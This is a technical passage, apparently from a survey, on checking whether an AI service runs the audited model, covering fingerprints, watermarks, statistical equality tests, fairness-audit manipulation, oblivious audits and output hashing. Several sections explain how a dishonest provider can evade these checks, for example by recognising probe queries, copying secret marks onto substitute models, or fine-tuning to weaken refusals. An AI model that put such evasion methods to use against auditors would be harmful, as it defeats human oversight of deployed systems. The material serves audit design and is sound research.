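Developers usually plant such a mark by fine-tuning the model on the secret pairs, along with ordinary examples so that it doesn't give the target answer to other questions. Some schemes edit selected weights directly. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network that takes a description of the trigger and answer and produces the necessary weight changes in a single pass. Once the developer has trained this network, adding another mark takes very little computation.

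Owners normally use several triggers and set a threshold for how many must produce the target answer. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each target answer, independently, its chance of getting at least 4 out of 16 right would be about 2 in a billion. The result also depends on how strictly the owner compares the answers. Requiring the exact target at the beginning gives few false matches but misses a marked model that adds a polite introduction. Accepting a keyword anywhere in the answer would catch that model but gives more false matches.

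A match shows that the service used a model with this secret pair trained into it, or that its operator knew the pair. It doesn't show that the model is unchanged. In *R-CoT* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on varying amounts of mathematics data and still detected a mark in the model's written reasoning in at least 95.73% of tests.

### A pattern in the text

Text watermarks leave a faint statistical pattern in everything a model writes. In a simple version, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", with a new division at every step. The software slightly raises the probability of green tokens. A reader with the key then counts them. If a text has $n$ tokens, of which $g$ are green, the score is

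$$z = \frac{g-n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}.$$

With 130 green tokens out of 200, $z$ is 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high by chance about once in 90,000 cases. More elaborate schemes also hide a message. *BiMark* (2025) gives an example in which a passage about food processors has a $z$-score of 17.57 and its tokens supply votes for the value of each bit of the message. The first bit got 24 votes for 0 and 96 for 1, and all 32 recovered bits were correct.

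Detecting a watermark in a model's output requires only the text and the key. But if the software that picks the tokens adds the watermark, a match is evidence about that software, and the provider could run any model with it. Some schemes avoid this by putting the watermark into the model's weights, such as the one in *Yet Another Watermark for Large Language Models* (Bao, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Even then, another model can acquire the watermark by training on watermarked text. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a case in which only 5% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked, but the resulting model still showed traces of the watermark (p < $10^{-6}$).

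*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a robust pattern with a fragile one. If only the robust pattern remains, somebody has probably edited the text. The method can reveal changes made to an answer after the model wrote it, but not changes to the model.

### LLMPrint searches for revealing prompts

Planting a mark is impossible if the model is already public, and undesirable if an auditor has already tested it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, present LLMPrint, which leaves the model alone and searches for prompts that reveal its peculiar preferences. Each prompt asks for a random word and ends with a string of tokens that the search has optimized. The aim is for the model to prefer one particular token, by a small margin, to another. If $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$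 are their logits, part of the quantity that the search minimizes is

$$-\log\mathrm{sigmoid}(\ell^+-\ell^-)+\alpha\,|\ell^+-\ell^-|.$$

The first term favours the chosen token, the second keeps the margin small, and a third makes all other tokens unlikely. A small margin is useful because a separately trained model is unlikely to have the same slight preference.

About 300 such prompts give a string of bits, one for each preference. The auditor obtains the corresponding bits from the deployed model, either from its token probabilities or by running each prompt 100 times and counting the answers. The fraction of matching bits has to exceed $\mu + zs$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of this fraction for models known to be unrelated, and $z$ sets how strict the test is.

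Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five base models and 693 fine-tuned or quantized variants. LLMPrint recognized between 87.5% and 96.7% of each base model's descendants when it had access to probabilities, depending on the model and the type of change, and between 81.2% and 98.4% when it had only the answers. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 1.5%. An earlier prompt-based method, TRAP, recognized 59.6% of Llama-3-8B's fine-tuned descendants but falsely flagged 50% of unrelated models. Most of the descendants that LLMPrint missed had become much worse at general tasks. Building the 300 prompts took about 60 hours on one graphics processor. A check took 14 seconds with probabilities and 28 minutes without them.

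This makes LLMPrint practical for detecting whether a provider has switched to another family of models. However, like the weight fingerprints, it accepts case C. It could also miss case D, in which another model answers some of the requests, because a few of that model's answers among 100 will often be outvoted. The prompts also have to stay secret. An adversary who knew them could evade the check completely, while one who knew only the general method mostly failed. Since a provider sees every prompt it receives, an auditor should expect each set to become less effective with use.

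### What a match is worth to an auditor

Most of these methods come from disputes between model owners and thieves. Designers try to make marks hard to remove because a thief wants to hide where a model came from. A dishonest provider under audit, however, wants the auditor to find the mark. It has the audited model and may have planted the mark itself. If it knows the trigger and answer, it can also train them into a cheaper model, and then both models in case D will pass. In case C, the provider doesn't need to retrain the mark, because a mark that survives ordinary fine-tuning is likely to survive fine-tuning that weakens refusals.

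An auditor could plant its own mark and keep the key secret. This would make it harder for the provider to put the same mark on a substitute, but the provider could still fine-tune the marked model. Planting the mark also alters the model, so the auditor would have to do it before the audit. The order matters most for text watermarks, which affect every answer. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, 2025) found that two common schemes made some models more helpful but less safe, and made others refuse too much. Generating two to four marked answers and having another model choose the best largely restored the original behaviour, but adding this step would also change the audited service.

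Marks are more useful for catching mistakes. If each audited version gives a different answer to the trigger question, a wrong answer can reveal that a careless provider is still running last month's version or has loaded an unmarked one. The auditor should first rule out innocent causes, such as a new system prompt or a filter that blocks the question.

To detect fine-tuning, an auditor needs a test whose result changes when the model is modified. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) describes methods that search for inputs that even a modified version of the same model is likely to answer differently. The verifier records the original model's answers and later compares them with the deployed model's. This is closer to what an audit requires, but a provider that recognizes the test inputs can send them to the original model and send all other inputs to a different one.

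### Committing to the key before release

Anyone who tries enough keys will find one that appears to match. If each wrong key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, someone who tries 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one match. Loosening the threshold afterwards is just as misleading. *Robust and Hard-to-Remove GNN Watermarking via Topological Invariant Perception* (Li and Shen, 2025) estimates this effect for a 128-bit mark in a network that processes graphs, such as molecules. Lowering the required number of correct bits from 94 to 92 raised the estimated false-match rate from 0.00000006 to 0.000078, a factor of 1,300.

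They recommend that the owner publish a timestamped commitment before releasing the model. The commitment should fix the test inputs, the key, the decoder that turns outputs into bits, the threshold, the procedure for estimating false matches, and a digest of the reference model. In a dispute, the owner reveals this material to an independent auditor, who checks it against the commitment and runs the test as specified. Nobody may retune the test, look for a better key, or leave out failed attempts.

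A commitment also prevents someone from finding an odd response in a published model and claiming to have planted it earlier. But *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a dishonest accuser could prepare evidence in advance that also matched independently trained models, including an image-recognition service from Amazon. The evidence therefore needs both a valid timestamp and tests on unrelated models, preferably ones that the accuser didn't choose.

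Marks that were never planted can serve as another control. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) applies this idea to training data. Each user receives $K$ marks at random, commits to one and plants only that one. The auditor later tests all $K$ and ranks them by how often the model gives the expected reply. If a positive result requires the planted mark to rank among the top $k$, the false-positive rate is at most $k/K$, which is 1% when the mark must rank first among 100.

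A trusted party has to keep the timestamps. *FIT-Print* (2025) notes that no institution did this for model marks at the time and suggests intellectual property offices or AI regulators for the role. For audits, a registry would protect honest providers from tests that someone adjusted after seeing the results, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest provider from copying a mark it knows.

### Marks against a hostile host

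Nasery and colleagues tested ten schemes that verifiers can check through a service's answers. They found that a hostile host could evade all ten while keeping the model useful. The host defeated 94% to 100% of the checks for nine schemes and 65% for the tenth, a text watermark that appears only in answers on a chosen subject. Nasery and colleagues consider this kind of watermark promising.

They make four recommendations to designers:

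- Test questions should be indistinguishable from those of ordinary users.
- The expected answers should not stand out in the model's logits.
- Verification should not depend on the model repeating a memorized answer exactly.
- Marks should be independent of each other, and nobody should be able to discover them by questioning the model.

LLMPrint wasn't among the ten, but its optimized strings of tokens hardly look like ordinary questions. In Hu and colleagues' own tests, a filter for unusual text blocked about a fifth of its prompts, but the rest still worked well.

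Nasery and colleagues assumed that the host had no other model of equal quality it could answer with. That is reasonable for a thief who has stolen the best model available to them, but a large provider under audit may have several equally good models.

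## Statistical tests of the model's answers

Fingerprints and planted marks generally survive changes to a model, so a match can't show that the provider hasn't changed the audited model. An auditor with a reference copy can instead send the same prompts to the copy and to the service and compare the answers. The auditor has to compare the distributions that the answers come from rather than individual answers, because the software usually picks tokens at random and the same model will answer the same prompt in different words.

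The auditor tests the exact equality described earlier, $Q(y|x)=P(y|x)$, where $P$ gives the reference copy's answer probabilities, $Q$ gives the service's, and $x$ is any prompt from the auditor's chosen distribution $\pi$. The auditor rejects equality if the answers differ by more than chance would explain. The false-alarm rate, usually set at 5%, is how often the test rejects an identical model. The power is how often it rejects a different model. If power is low, a pass is only weak evidence that the models match. A pass also covers only the prompts in $\pi$, so an auditor who cares about refusals should include requests the model ought to refuse.

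These tests ignore the weights, so they accept case A, the reordered network, apart from rare rounding effects.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference between two sets of answers by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If the service runs a different model, its answers should resemble each other more than they resemble the reference copy's. The measure of resemblance, called a Hamming kernel, is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token:

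$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}.$$

The discrepancy for a prompt is then

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')],$$

and the test averages it over the prompts.

For example, suppose the reference copy answers a prompt twice, with "a red car" and "a red bus", the service answers it with "a blue car" and "a blue van", and each word is one token. The reference copy's two answers match in two positions, and so do the service's. A reference answer and a service answer match in 1.25 positions on average. The estimated discrepancy is $2+2-2\times1.25=1.5$.

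To find out how often chance alone would produce such a value, the auditor pools the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the discrepancy each time. The p-value is the share of these splits with a discrepancy at least as large as the original. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, with discrepancies of 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the p-value here is 1/3 and the auditor learns almost nothing. With ten answers from each side, there are 92,378 possible splits, which is enough for a useful test.

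The Hamming kernel compares answers one position at a time, so it can miss differences in how words combine. If the reference copy outputs "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, and the service outputs "red bus" or "blue car" with equal probability, the measured discrepancy is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because kernels that can detect every difference need far more answers.

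The evaluation covered five open models and used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with about ten answers per prompt of up to 50 tokens each. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic, but that weakness would matter to few auditors.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code. Even after a single pass through the examples, the test could distinguish the fine-tuned model from the original more than half the time by its continuations of Wikipedia text. This suggests that fine-tuning often changes answers on unrelated subjects too, which is encouraging for detecting case C, the copy that someone has fine-tuned to refuse less. A small, targeted edit might change those answers much less.

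Commercial services often return plain text instead of tokens, so the auditor has to compare characters, which weakens the test. With Llama-3.1 8B as the reference, the test still detected unrelated models and a 4-bit copy every time. It detected the older Llama-3 8B 76% of the time, but an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

When the provider is allowed to use either of two configurations, such as 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, Gao and colleagues test the service against both and reject it only if it differs from both. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% but reduces the test's power. The same rule could cover a longer list of permitted settings, like the nine in Lu and colleagues' deployment contract. Each of Gao and colleagues' audits of a commercial service cost less than a dollar.

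### The rank-based uniformity test

Model Equality Testing needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider may notice the repetition. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a method that sends each prompt to the service only once. It works as follows:

1. Send a prompt to the service once and to the reference copy $m$ times, for example 100.
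2. Score every answer by how surprising it is to the reference copy. At each position, the copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. If an answer's four tokens rank 1st, 1st, 3rd and 2nd, its score is $(0+0+1.10+0.69)/4=0.45$.
3. Find where the service's score $s_i$ falls among the reference scores $s_{ij}$:

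$$r_i=\frac1m\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m\mathbf 1\{s_i>s_{ij}\}+U_i\sum_{j=1}^m\mathbf 1\{s_i=s_{ij}\}\Big),$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service's answer is more surprising than 80 of the 100 reference answers and ties with none, $r_i$ is 0.80.

4. Repeat for $n$ prompts and test whether the values of $r_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the audited model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, and every position in the ranking is equally likely. Zhu and colleagues measure the departure from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

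$$\omega^2=\frac1{12n}+\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\frac{2i-1}{2n}-r_{(i)}\Big)^2,$$

where $r_{(1)}\le\dots\le r_{(n)}$ are the values in ascending order. With four prompts, the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.023, which is close to the minimum. The values 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. An identical model would exceed about 0.45 only 5% of the time, so the auditor would reject.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with Model Equality Testing on prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, allowing each method 100 queries. They varied the altered model's share of the answers from 0 to 100% and averaged each test's power over these shares. A test that could not detect the altered model would score 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

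| Change to the model | Uniformity test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B at 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B at 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B at 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden prompt that disables safety rules (two models, three prompts) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

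The uniformity test also did better against fine-tuned copies, including two that Zhu and colleagues had trained on harmful answers, and against replacement with another model. It could detect fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. It is also less sensitive to trivial formatting differences. One commercial service left out the space at the start of every answer, which alone made Model Equality Testing reject it every time.

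Its main drawback is that the auditor must be able to run the reference copy and see how it ranks tokens. Model Equality Testing needs only samples, which another trusted service could supply.

### What text leaves out, and what log-probabilities add

Neither test reliably detects 8-bit copies of small models, and simpler methods do no better. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of text classifier to distinguish the answers of four open models from those of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training examples for each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing. An earlier study used the same kind of classifier to distinguish different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same series with about 80%.

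Benchmark scores barely helped to tell models apart. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%, a difference that a provider could attribute to its sampling settings. When models were asked what they were, their answers revealed their family at best. The answers gave the correct size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could make them name a different model.

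If nobody can tell an 8-bit copy from the original by its ordinary answers, the copy has probably kept most of the audited behavior. But a finding with a narrow margin may not carry over. In Zhang and Chu's employment audit, for example, the 8-bit version passed a fairness limit that the reference failed.

Log-probabilities can reveal much smaller changes than text alone. Suppose the reference copy gives the answer "yes" a probability of 0.80 and a quantized copy gives it 0.78. An auditor who sees only the text would need about 3,200 answers for an 80% chance of noticing the difference. If the service returns log-probabilities, a single "yes" has a log-probability of −0.248 instead of −0.223. The auditor only has to run the reference copy on the same text and compare the log-probabilities at each token.

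Even honest services don't reproduce these log-probabilities exactly. Cai and colleagues ran the same models on two types of processor and with different serving software, and the log-probabilities already varied within the first 20 tokens. Real services also process many customers' requests together, which changes the rounding. The auditor therefore needs to allow a tolerance, and a change of 0.025, for example, could easily fall within it.

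In the first version of their paper, Cai and colleagues called log-probabilities the strongest software technique, though not accurate enough and dependent on the provider's willingness to release them. But in the abstract of a later version, they conclude that variation between runs in real services defeats the method, and that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable". They recommend trusted hardware instead.

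That verdict is fair only if the auditor has to catch every substitution by a dishonest provider. When the provider is merely careless, the tests are useful because they detect a wrong model or a 4-bit copy quite often and cost very little.

### Testing the choice of tools

Many services now act as agents, in which the model calls tools such as a calendar or an e-mail program. The service may return the call without any text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests such services by the tools they choose. The auditor describes a neutral task, such as scheduling a meeting, and offers several tools that would do it equally well. Models develop preferences in training, so how often a model chooses each tool can serve as a fingerprint.

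The standard version uses 20 tasks with 50 queries each. The auditor shuffles the order of the tools every time and keeps their descriptions similar in length, so that neither affects the choice. If $\varphi_k^R$ and $\varphi_k^S$ list the shares of each choice on task $k$ for the reference and the service, the test statistic is, up to a constant factor,

$$T=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\varphi_k^R-\varphi_k^S\rVert^2.$$

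If the reference picks three tools 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and the service picks them 40%, 40% and 20%, the task contributes $0.2^2+0.1^2+0.1^2=0.06$ to the test statistic. Shuffling the answers between the reference and the service within each task gives the p-value, as in Model Equality Testing.

Wang and colleagues compared 36 open models, which form 630 pairs. AgentProv told every pair apart and never rejected a model compared with itself. The two text-based tests, the uniformity test and Model Equality Testing, also told every pair apart, but they were more likely to reject a model when only its system prompt had changed. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts to five small models without changing the weights, AgentProv rejected 1 of 15 combinations, the uniformity test 8 and Model Equality Testing 10. A system prompt consisting of a single space made Model Equality Testing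 reject three of the five models.

Wang and colleagues count all these rejections as false alarms. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, count the detection of a hidden prompt as a success. Both are reasonable, because they are testing different things. AgentProv is meant to identify the model, and tolerating case E, the same weights under a different hidden prompt, is part of its design. An auditor whose findings depend on the system prompt needs a test that reacts to it. Running both kinds could be informative: if the text has changed but the tool choices haven't, a new prompt is a more likely explanation than a new model. (A prompt that turns off refusals would probably leave the choice of calendar unchanged, so a pass from AgentProv alone says little about safety.)

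An audit of this size takes 1,000 queries and costs less than a dollar. For a closed model, Wang and colleagues use the developer's official service as the reference. This works for checking a reseller, but an auditor checking the developer itself needs its own reference copy of the model.

### Mixtures and recognized questions

In case D, another model answers some of the requests and the audited model answers the rest. Cai and colleagues tested such mixtures with Model Equality Testing, using 8-bit copies of two models with 70 billion weights. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than raising alarms at random. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from an 8-bit copy.

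AgentProv can miss much larger shares of substituted answers. Wang and colleagues simulated a service that was supposed to run GPT-4o but sent some requests to the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. The test accepted the service when half the answers came from GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, it accepted the service when the smaller model gave 60% of the answers. Wang and colleagues point out that a provider saves less if it must run the real model for so many requests. Still, a service could pass the test while users get most of their answers from an unaudited model.

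These tests look for a shift in the overall distribution, which a small share of substitutes barely moves. A test would do better if single answers could reveal the substitute. Suppose 5% of requests go to a substitute, chosen at random, and the auditor has probes that are perfectly diagnostic, meaning that one answer always shows which model wrote it. The chance that at least one of 50 probes reaches the substitute is

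$$1-(1-0.05)^{50}=0.92.$$

If only 1% of requests go to the substitute, and every answer from it gives it away, 50 probes have a 39% chance of detecting it. The auditor needs 299 probes to raise that chance to 95%. Real probes are less revealing. If only one in ten of the substitute's answers gives it away, 50 probes have just a 22% chance of detecting a substitute that handles 5% of requests, even if the audited model never causes a false alarm.

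All these figures hold only if the provider treats probes like any other request. If it recognizes nine out of ten probes and sends those to the audited model, the chance of detection with perfectly diagnostic probes also falls to 22%. If it does this with every probe, the auditor detects nothing, no matter how many probes they send.

The uniformity test addresses this problem by using prompts that people actually sent to a chatbot, without repeating any, which is an improvement over asking for 25 Wikipedia continuations ten times each. Zhu and colleagues, who presented the method at the ICLR conference in 2026, argue that it is robust to providers that reroute suspicious queries because its prompts have no detectable pattern. They acknowledge that they haven't tested it against a provider that fully understands the method. Ordinary-looking prompts also don't help the auditor detect an 8-bit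 copy, and they don't hide an account that the provider already knows belongs to an auditor.

AgentProv relies on fresh questions. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices. The imitation passed the test on tasks it had learned but failed on new ones (p = 0.013). They therefore recommend that auditors keep some tasks private and replace them regularly.

### Audits that the provider can manipulate

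Researchers have studied the general form of this problem mostly for fairness audits, in which a model accepts or rejects people and the auditor measures the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) consider a provider that answers every audit question truthfully and then switches to another model. The new model must give the same answers to the questions already asked, because the auditor could ask them again. The auditor wants to know how much the gap can change under this constraint.

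Suppose a provider has 500 male and 500 female applicants, and the auditor asks about 50 of each. The model accepts 25 men and 25 women, so the gap is zero. After the audit, a sufficiently flexible model can keep these 100 answers, accept all the other men and reject all the other women. It then accepts 95% of men and 5% of women, a gap of 0.9. It could equally produce a gap of −0.9. In general, if the auditor has asked about shares $s_1$ and $s_0$ of the two groups, the possible gaps span a range of

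$$2-(s_1+s_0),$$

which is 1.8 here. The formula depends only on how many people from each group the auditor asked about, and not on which ones. If a model can fit any pattern of answers, no clever choice of questions will therefore constrain it better than a random sample.

An auditor can infer more from each answer when the model is less flexible. If the provider must use a linear formula with a few weights, for example, each answer limits how the formula can treat similar applicants. Godinot and colleagues tested 500 configurations of four kinds of model on three datasets, with audits that covered 10% of the people. The provider could change the gap more after the audit if the model had more capacity, meaning the ability to fit arbitrary answers. The range of gaps the provider could produce came close to its maximum of 2 on two of the datasets, but the effect was weaker on the third. These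 experiments used small classifiers. Language models have far more capacity, so the problem should be at least as severe for them. An auditor who repeats the same questions a year later and gets the same answers has therefore learned little about the rest of the model's behavior.

A provider that lies during the audit is even harder to catch. Regulators often rely on an interface that the provider builds for auditors, and the provider can connect a better-behaved model to it. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues) shows that if this interface is the auditor's only source, any manipulation that satisfies the fairness threshold is undetectable, because the answers are exactly what an honest, fair provider would have given.

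Their remedy is a second source of answers that the provider doesn't control, or can't tell from ordinary use, such as decisions collected through the normal user interface. The two sources may record different information, so some answers will seem to conflict even if the provider is honest. Suppose the auditor's method of matching them is right with probability $p$, and the provider has altered a share $\gamma$ of the answers. The probability of a conflict is then

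$$\gamma p+(1-\gamma)(1-p).$$

In an experiment on census income data, the auditor had to guess each person's gender from their name, and the guesses were right 94.2% of the time ($p=0.942$). At that rate, 127 cross-checks would produce about 7 conflicts if the provider was honest and about 19 if it had altered 10% of its answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues detected the manipulation in 70% of cases with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries. They also prove that the auditor must estimate $p$ from independent data, because a provider that can influence the estimate can pass off its changes as matching errors.

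For language models, the auditor could send the same prompts through the official audit interface and through ordinary accounts, then compare the two sets of answers with Model Equality Testing. This would need no reference copy of the model. It would reveal a provider that gives auditors a different model, provided that the provider can't tell the ordinary accounts belong to the auditor.

Data that the auditor already holds can also expose false answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) describes a test in which the auditor compares the provider's answers with examples whose correct answers are known. If the provider makes far more errors on them than a competent model would, it has probably altered its answers to appear fair. The test works only while the examples are secret, because a provider that knows them can always choose answers that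 are both fair and accurate enough to seem honest. A public benchmark therefore offers no protection.

### Hiding the questions

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, use cryptography to hide which answers the auditor examines. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate questions.
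2. The provider answers all of them, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a commitment to the table.
3. The auditor secretly picks a random subset and retrieves those answers by private information retrieval, a method of reading an entry from a database without revealing which one.
4. The auditor computes the fairness gap from the retrieved answers.

The retrieval relies on encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. To get the third answer from a table containing 1, 0, 1, 1, the auditor sends the numbers 0, 0, 1, 0, each encrypted. The provider multiplies each answer by the corresponding encrypted number and adds up the results. The sum is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can read. The commitment prevents the provider from changing the table.

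To see the benefit, suppose an ordinary audit covers 400 people, half from each group, and the model exceeds the permitted gap by 0.01. A provider that knows the 400 questions can pass by changing two answers, since each change moves one group's rate by 1/200. Now suppose the auditor hides the 400 among 2,000 candidates. According to the formula in the paper, changing

$$\Big(0.01+\sqrt{\tfrac{2\ln(4/0.05)}{200}}\Big)\times 1{,}000\approx 220$$

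answers gives the provider a 95% chance of passing. The square root is a safety margin, which the provider needs because it can't predict which sample the auditor will draw.

More changes are easier to detect. The auditor includes a few canaries, questions whose true answers it already knows, for instance because it asked them earlier through the public service. If the provider changes $m$ of $N$ answers and fails to recognize a canary with probability $q$, then $k$ canaries reveal the manipulation with probability

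$$1-(1-qm/N)^k.$$

With five canaries and $q=0.8$, this is 2% for 2 changes out of 400 and 37% for 220 out of 2,000.

These numbers overstate the protection, because the formula gives a number of changes that is enough for the provider to pass, and a smaller number can also work. If the model accepts about half of each group, a standard approximation shows that the provider needs about 84 changes for a 95% chance of passing, which lowers the detection rate to 16%. A provider that accepts roughly even odds of passing needs only 10 changes, and the canaries then catch it 2% of the time, as in the ordinary audit.

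In Godinot and colleagues' experiments, the protocol roughly doubled the detection rate in most cases. With 50 canaries, the detection rate rose from 68% to 90% in an audit of racial bias in predictions of reoffending. In an audit of hate-speech detection, where one group made up only 8% of the examples, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. Small groups are a problem because a few changed answers can shift their rates.

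Retrieving an entry cryptographically takes about a millisecond from a table of 128 kilobytes and 3.6 seconds from one of 8 gigabytes, with at most a few megabytes of traffic. The larger burden is on the provider, which has to answer every candidate question, five times as many as the auditor examines in the example above. This takes a modest amount of computation for a yes-or-no classifier but could take a lot for a language model that writes long answers.

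The protocol hides which questions count, but the provider still knows it is being audited, so it could run the audited model on the whole candidate set and serve the public with another one. Only the canaries connect the table to the deployed model, and only if the auditor collected their answers through ordinary use. Canaries would be harder to interpret with language models, since an honest service may word its answer differently each time.

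Godinot and colleagues mention a stronger alternative, in which the auditor sends encrypted questions and the provider runs the model on them without being able to read them. This would remove the need for a shared list of candidates. But running a model on encrypted data is slow, and the provider often has to replace some of the model's operations with approximations. In that case, the auditor would also have to check that the modified model still behaves like the audited one.

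## Functional hashes and replay against a reference copy

An auditor with a reference copy can compute a functional hash, a short digest of the model's outputs. The auditor chooses some inputs, runs the model on them, rounds the outputs and hashes them in a fixed order. For the two-neuron network $f$ from earlier, the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 give the outputs 4, 6, 11, 16 and 27. Its reordered, rescaled version $g$ gives the same outputs, so the functional hashes match although the files differ. Unlike a hash of canonical weights, a functional hash doesn't require knowing which symmetries the provider used, because it depends only on the outputs.

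The evidence a match provides depends on the inputs. If two models disagree on a share $p$ of the inputs from some distribution, the chance that they agree on all of $n$ independent random draws is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. So if 3,000 random inputs all agree, the auditor can be 95% confident that the models disagree on less than about 0.1% of such inputs. For a service with a million similar requests a day, that still allows almost 1,000 different answers daily. The bound doesn't cover inputs outside the tested distribution, such as a secret trigger phrase.

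Choosing inputs that are highly sensitive to changes in the model may not help, because a provider can recognize them. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, the inputs found by all five methods lost their advantage over genuine inputs once the provider used suitable filtering. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that a provider can adapt to public test inputs, so only private ones still reveal changes to the model.

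### Why two honest runs can differ

A hash of unrounded outputs would reject many honest providers, because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. On a computer that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 gives 101.

Providers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the order in which the software adds numbers depends on the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that kernels, the small programs that do this arithmetic, give the same result for the same input, but that a request's result can change with the batch size. The last digits of an answer's probabilities can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service.

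These differences can change the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model 1,000 times on the same input. The runs produced 80 different answers, even though the software always took the most probable token. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model matched the first run token for token.

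As with canonical weights, rounding the outputs before hashing helps only partly, because a single number near a rounding boundary can round the other way and change the whole hash.

Providers can remove the variation by using kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published such kernels in September 2025. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that they gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model but reduced throughput by about 61.5% in a basic implementation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports a loss of about 20%. The slowdown seems to be shrinking, since *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes such kernels with minimal overhead. According to *Vosti* (2026), the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang have introduced related modes.

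Cankaya argues that providers can keep their ordinary kernels if they record the causes of the variation. In tests on Nvidia processors, repeated runs matched bit for bit when five things stayed the same:

- the type of processor
- the exact weights, in the number format that the provider deployed
- the way the provider split the model across processors
- the software versions, including any custom kernels
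- the batch size at each step.

The exceptions were a few quantized models whose software added partial results in whatever order they arrived.

A verifier with this information doesn't need the same processors. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia processors on an ordinary CPU. For one attention block and a text of 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched. When the numbers match exactly, an ordinary hash works again. It can be very small, because a hash of the last layer's hidden state at the last token of a long text is sensitive to nearly all the computation that led to it.

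But such a hash is no longer invariant to symmetries, because reordering a layer's neurons changes the order of the additions, which can change the last bits of the result. The verifier would therefore need the provider's rewritten file and a separate check that it is equivalent to the audited one.

### Digests that tolerate small differences

If a provider doesn't record all this, the verifier needs a digest that changes only slightly when the numbers do. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the final hidden state. Every 32 tokens, the provider encodes the 128 largest coordinates and their positions as a polynomial that takes up 258 bytes. It uses the largest coordinates because rounding errors mostly affect small values. The verifier runs the reference copy on the same text and compares its values with the recorded ones.

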